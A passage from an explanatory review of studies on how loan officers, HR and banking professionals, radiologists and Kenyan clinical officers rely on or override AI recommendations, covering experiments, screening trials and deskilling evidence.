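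Reviewers could still have raised rates too far. They could identify the same risky borrowers whether they added one percentage point or three, but adding three would overcharge those borrowers if one covered the risk. Woo and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have added a safety margin because they were unsure about the algorithm or worried about being blamed for a default. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that human review helps spot risk than that reviewers set the right rates.

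### Simpler scores for loan specialists

An officer who has only the application file has less to add. In an online experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong gave 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience, simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. The specialists decided whether to approve each one and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The applicants had all received loans, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time.

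The specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI's score reflected. Their best policy was to approve every applicant whose AI-estimated probability of repayment was above 50% and refuse everyone else. Many did not follow this policy, and Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether a less detailed score would bring them closer to it. For each decision, the specialists saw the exact probability, no AI score, or only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

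Giving a specialist less information can improve her decision. Suppose, as a made-up example, that she puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 30%, while the AI correctly puts it at 60%. If she averages the two, she gets 45% and refuses the loan. Now suppose she learns only that the AI's score is above 50%, and that applicants with such scores have an 80% chance of repaying on average. The average of 30% and 80% is 55%, so she approves it. The second message is also true, but it raises her estimate more because it groups this applicant's mildly favourable score with very favourable ones.

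The same message can also lead her to refuse a good applicant. If her own estimate is 15% and the AI's score is 90%, the exact score brings her average to 52.5% and she approves, but the simpler message brings it to only 47.5% and she refuses. Whether simplifying the score helps overall depends on how often each situation occurs.

In the experiment, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with the 50% threshold than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the exact score. The other two thresholds worked less well, so the benefit did not come from simplicity alone. Even with the 50% threshold, specialists were about 6 points less accurate than if they had always followed the AI.

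Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it because they were more willing to rely on it. Less experienced specialists also gained more. Using a statistical model, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing each person's threshold from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

The 50% threshold suits an experiment in which both kinds of error cost the same. A bank that gains $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $9,000 from a default should set the threshold at a 90% chance of repayment. A simpler score could also do harm where officers have good soft information, because they would no longer know whether an applicant had narrowly passed the threshold or was far above it.

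### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

Regulators want people to catch AI's unfair recommendations as well as its inaccurate ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study of 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Half worked in banking and half in human resources.

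The researchers first had 528 members of the public play a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to return. They also added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. The professionals were later shown pairs of these people and chose one from each pair as a borrower or an employee. They earned money based on how much the borrower had returned or how many sums the employee had solved.

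One group of professionals chose without AI. A second group had recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that following the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one candidate clearly higher, professionals chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but those who had an AI earned no more than those who did not. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion.

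Professionals with the generic AI followed it too little to earn more money, but they still adopted some of its bias. They favoured men and also discriminated against Italians, whereas professionals without AI tended to favour women and those with the fair AI showed no gender preference.

The case for following the AI was probably stronger in this experiment than it would be at a bank. The researchers trained the AI on the same 528 people whom the professionals then judged, and did not test it on anyone else. Rejecting its advice led to worse decisions, but it was not clearly unreasonable, because the professionals could not have known how well the AI would do. Professionals interviewed afterwards wanted more guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

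### When an override adds value

Loan officers are most likely to improve on a credit model when they have information the model could not use or notice that the reasons given for its prediction conflict. They are more likely to add error when they reassess data the model has already used, and personal ties or pressure to approve loans can bias their decisions. To benefit from overrides, officers have to tell these situations apart.

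Experiments on forecasting demand suggest that people have difficulty judging when to overrule an algorithm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to give an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. They therefore follow it too closely when they have valuable information of their own and not closely enough when they don't. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them distinguish the two situations. A lender could do the same by showing loan officers that the model includes an applicant's other debts but not the family's willingness to help.

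The loan specialists and the European professionals relied on AI too little, since they had nothing useful to add and would have been more accurate if they had followed it. The field studies do not support as clear a conclusion. None compares officers' first judgments with their final decisions, so the strict rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are unknown.

At the Chinese company, loan officers often overruled the AI when it recommended refusal but, according to the company, rarely refused an applicant it had approved. They may have trusted its approvals too much and its refusals too little. But the company also judged officers by how many loans they approved, which gave them a reason to decide this way whatever they thought of the AI.

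## Whether laboratory findings hold in hospitals and clinics

The loan officers' decisions came from real work, but most of the evidence on doctors comes from experiments in which no patient was at risk. Some of these experiments differ greatly from routine care. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency physicians in Turkey viewed 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax, a pocket of air that can collapse the lung. The AI was right about all 20. When physicians had overlooked a small pneumothorax and the AI then flagged it, they said they would order a CT scan 62% of the time. Following the AI was never a mistake in this study, but in breast screening most of an AI's flags are false alarms, because radiologists find cancer in about six women per thousand.

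### The Swedish screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score, with the AI helping to find suspicious areas.

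| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial that Sánchez summarises. That analysis also found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The 12% drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the result met the trial's main test of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

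The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, and others may grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

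This mammography trial is more useful to a health service deciding whether to adopt AI than any laboratory rate of over-reliance, because it tests the whole system on real patients. But the result combines the effects of how the AI sorted the mammograms, what it marked on the images and how radiologists responded to the marks, so it cannot show what radiologists did when a particular suggestion was wrong.

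| | Found among the 90 marked | Found among the 10 missed by the AI | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 66 | 8 | 74 |
| Radiologists with AI | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The totals are close to those in the Swedish trial, but these radiologists find only half as many of the cancers the AI missed. Taib and colleagues measured roughly the same loss in their eye-tracking study. The Swedish trial's results are therefore consistent with either serious over-reliance or none on the rare occasions when the AI misses a cancer.

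Results also depend on how a programme uses the AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that when AI replaced one of the radiologists, the change in the number of women recalled for further tests ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The largest increases came from programmes that recalled a woman if either reader flagged her mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the Swedish trial with two other prospective studies, because they were designed to answer different questions. Of the three, a Korean study comes closest to testing AI as advice to a single doctor, since one radiologist read each mammogram. With AI support, cancer detection was 13.8% higher and recalls did not change significantly.

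### When radiologists accept or dismiss a flag

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites and recorded how radiologists responded to individual AI flags. For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used the AI. One feature of the AI works like a judgment-first experiment. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without a flag. If she calls it unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows her the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider.

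Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times (48%). An accepted alert sends the case to a conference of at least three radiologists, who decide whether to recall the woman. They recalled 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer.

Four-fifths of the accepted alerts were mistakes by the outcome standard, because no cancer was confirmed. Accepting them still looks sensible by the policy standard, because doing so led at first only to a discussion among colleagues, and 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. However, the AI cannot be credited with all 204 cancers, since the other radiologist may have spotted some of them independently.

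The 1,156 dismissed alerts are harder to judge because, as with refused loans, the decision makes the outcome hard to observe. A woman who is not recalled has no further tests, and if she has cancer, it may not appear for years.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a smaller German study, two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's result. The AI could then send a case to the conference on its own.

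| | Eisemann and colleagues | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms the AI flagged | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Flags that contradicted radiologists | 2,233 | 861 |
| Women then recalled | 541 (24%) | 149 (17%) |
| Cancers found | 204 (9.1%) | 10 (1.2%) |

Radiologists in the smaller study acted on a smaller share of the flags, but they didn't necessarily trust AI less. Their AI flagged far more mammograms, so each flag was weaker evidence of cancer. The comparison also favours the AI in the larger study, because a flag there had to contradict only one radiologist rather than both.

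The larger study also contains weak evidence of over-reliance. Its AI labelled more than half of all mammograms "normal". In the control group, where radiologists could not see the label, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms labelled normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. The label may have made radiologists less watchful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label.

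But this comparison rests on only 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so the two groups of mammograms may have differed. Even if the label caused the whole difference, radiologists would have missed about one more cancer per 10,000 labelled mammograms because of it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI found ten more cancers per 10,000 women than screening without it. The study lists the company that makes the AI among its affiliations.

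### Warnings that clinicians leave unanswered

Outside screening, the best evidence on how clinicians treat AI advice comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Since 2024, the officers have had a tool called AI Consult, which uses an LLM to comment on their notes.

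In the original version of the decision support system, clinicians clicked a button to ask the AI for advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from mid-2024. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the AI. In 362 cases, the clinician's plan was potentially harmful and the AI gave helpful advice, but the clinician kept to the plan.

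Clinicians also seemed to choose badly which advice to take, adopting at least part of 67 of the 115 recommendations that reviewers considered harmful (58%) but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The 58% probably overstates how readily they followed harmful advice. When the researchers audited the cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. The strict measure of over-reliance would exclude such cases because the clinician and the AI agreed from the start.

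Penda then rebuilt the tool so that it checks notes automatically. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice that clinicians may open, and a red pop-up warns of a safety problem. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red warning before they continue, but they can leave their decision unchanged. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) analysed 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with the tool with those assigned to work without it. The tool also ran in the background for the second group, hidden from the clinicians, so the researchers knew which warnings it would have given.

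At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so showing clinicians the warnings had achieved little. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda had made several changes:

- Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.
- Colleagues coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines.
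- Managers told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their peers.

Penda made these changes at about the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. Together, they suggest that clinicians had ignored many warnings because of timing and habit rather than distrust of AI.

The tool seemed to prevent more errors as clinicians acted on more warnings. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the following weeks, the reductions were 16% and 13%. The physicians who rated the visits did not know which clinicians had the tool, but they agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

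The ratings also show that leaving a warning unresolved was not always a mistake. The physicians who rated the visits found a diagnostic error in 46% of those that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green tick. The warnings were informative, but the physicians saw no serious error in the diagnosis in more than half of the visits that ended with a red warning.

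Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes in a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. The trial added no incentives to use the AI tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

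The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest benefit. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A few such cases would hardly change the average. Clinicians with the tool recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often, but they could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so this doesn't necessarily mean their patients received better care.

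A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The panel judged 716 of these responses unjustified. Since only 82 warnings were neutral or unsafe, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to safe and appropriate warnings. This is some of the strongest evidence that clinicians rely on AI too little in routine care. However, the clinicians had met the patients and may have had reasons they did not write down.

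Doctors may be right to override most alerts from a model that predicts poorly. Sánchez describes an AI model already in clinical use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent evaluation, it had an AUC of only 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Fear of legal liability could make doctors rely either more or less on AI advice. A doctor who dismisses a recorded AI warning and misses a disease leaves evidence that could be used against her, so she has a reason to act even on weak warnings. But she may also be liable if she departs from standard care on an AI's advice and the patient is harmed, which could lead her to ignore unusual advice. Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that fear of lawsuits explained how their radiologists used AI. However, those radiologists were reading past patients' X-rays for an experiment, so a missed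 finding could not have led to a lawsuit.

### Skill after months of AI use

Most experiments are short, whereas doctors may work with an AI for years. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors in Poland became worse at colonoscopy without AI after getting used to it. According to Sánchez, the doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% after they had used it routinely.

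If AI caused this fall, doctors working without it were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study compared two periods, and the fall may have had other causes. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been busier. Sánchez therefore treats the result as preliminary evidence that AI erodes skill, which still needs testing.

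Even if performance really fell, doctors may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect help, rather than because they had lost skill. A reminder might then restore their performance, whereas lost skill would require practice. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test both groups without it.

The possible loss of skill is smaller than the benefit of having AI available. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%, gains of about 14 and 9 points. If doctors gain 9 points with AI and lose 6 without it, they find adenomas in fewer colonoscopies overall only if AI is unavailable in more than 60% of them. This rough calculation assumes that any loss of skill does not affect colonoscopies done with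 AI, but it may well do so, because only the doctor can catch an adenoma that the AI misses.

Doctors' ability to catch the AI's mistakes could weaken just as they come to rely on it more. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected far fewer of the AI's flags by the second year. The study did not test whether their own skill was also fading, which would have made it harder for them to tell which flags to reject.

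Clinicians in Kenya seemed to learn from AI. Korom and colleagues recorded how often AI Consult's first check of a clinician's notes produced a red warning. Among clinicians who could see the warnings, the rate fell from 45% to 35% of visits during the study, while among the others it stayed between 45% and 50%. The results may differ from those in Poland because AI Consult responds to what clinicians have already written, so they still have to think for themselves, whereas the colonoscopy systems point out growths while the doctor is searching. But the researchers did not test the Kenyan clinicians without the tool, and some may just have learned to write notes that did not set off a warning.
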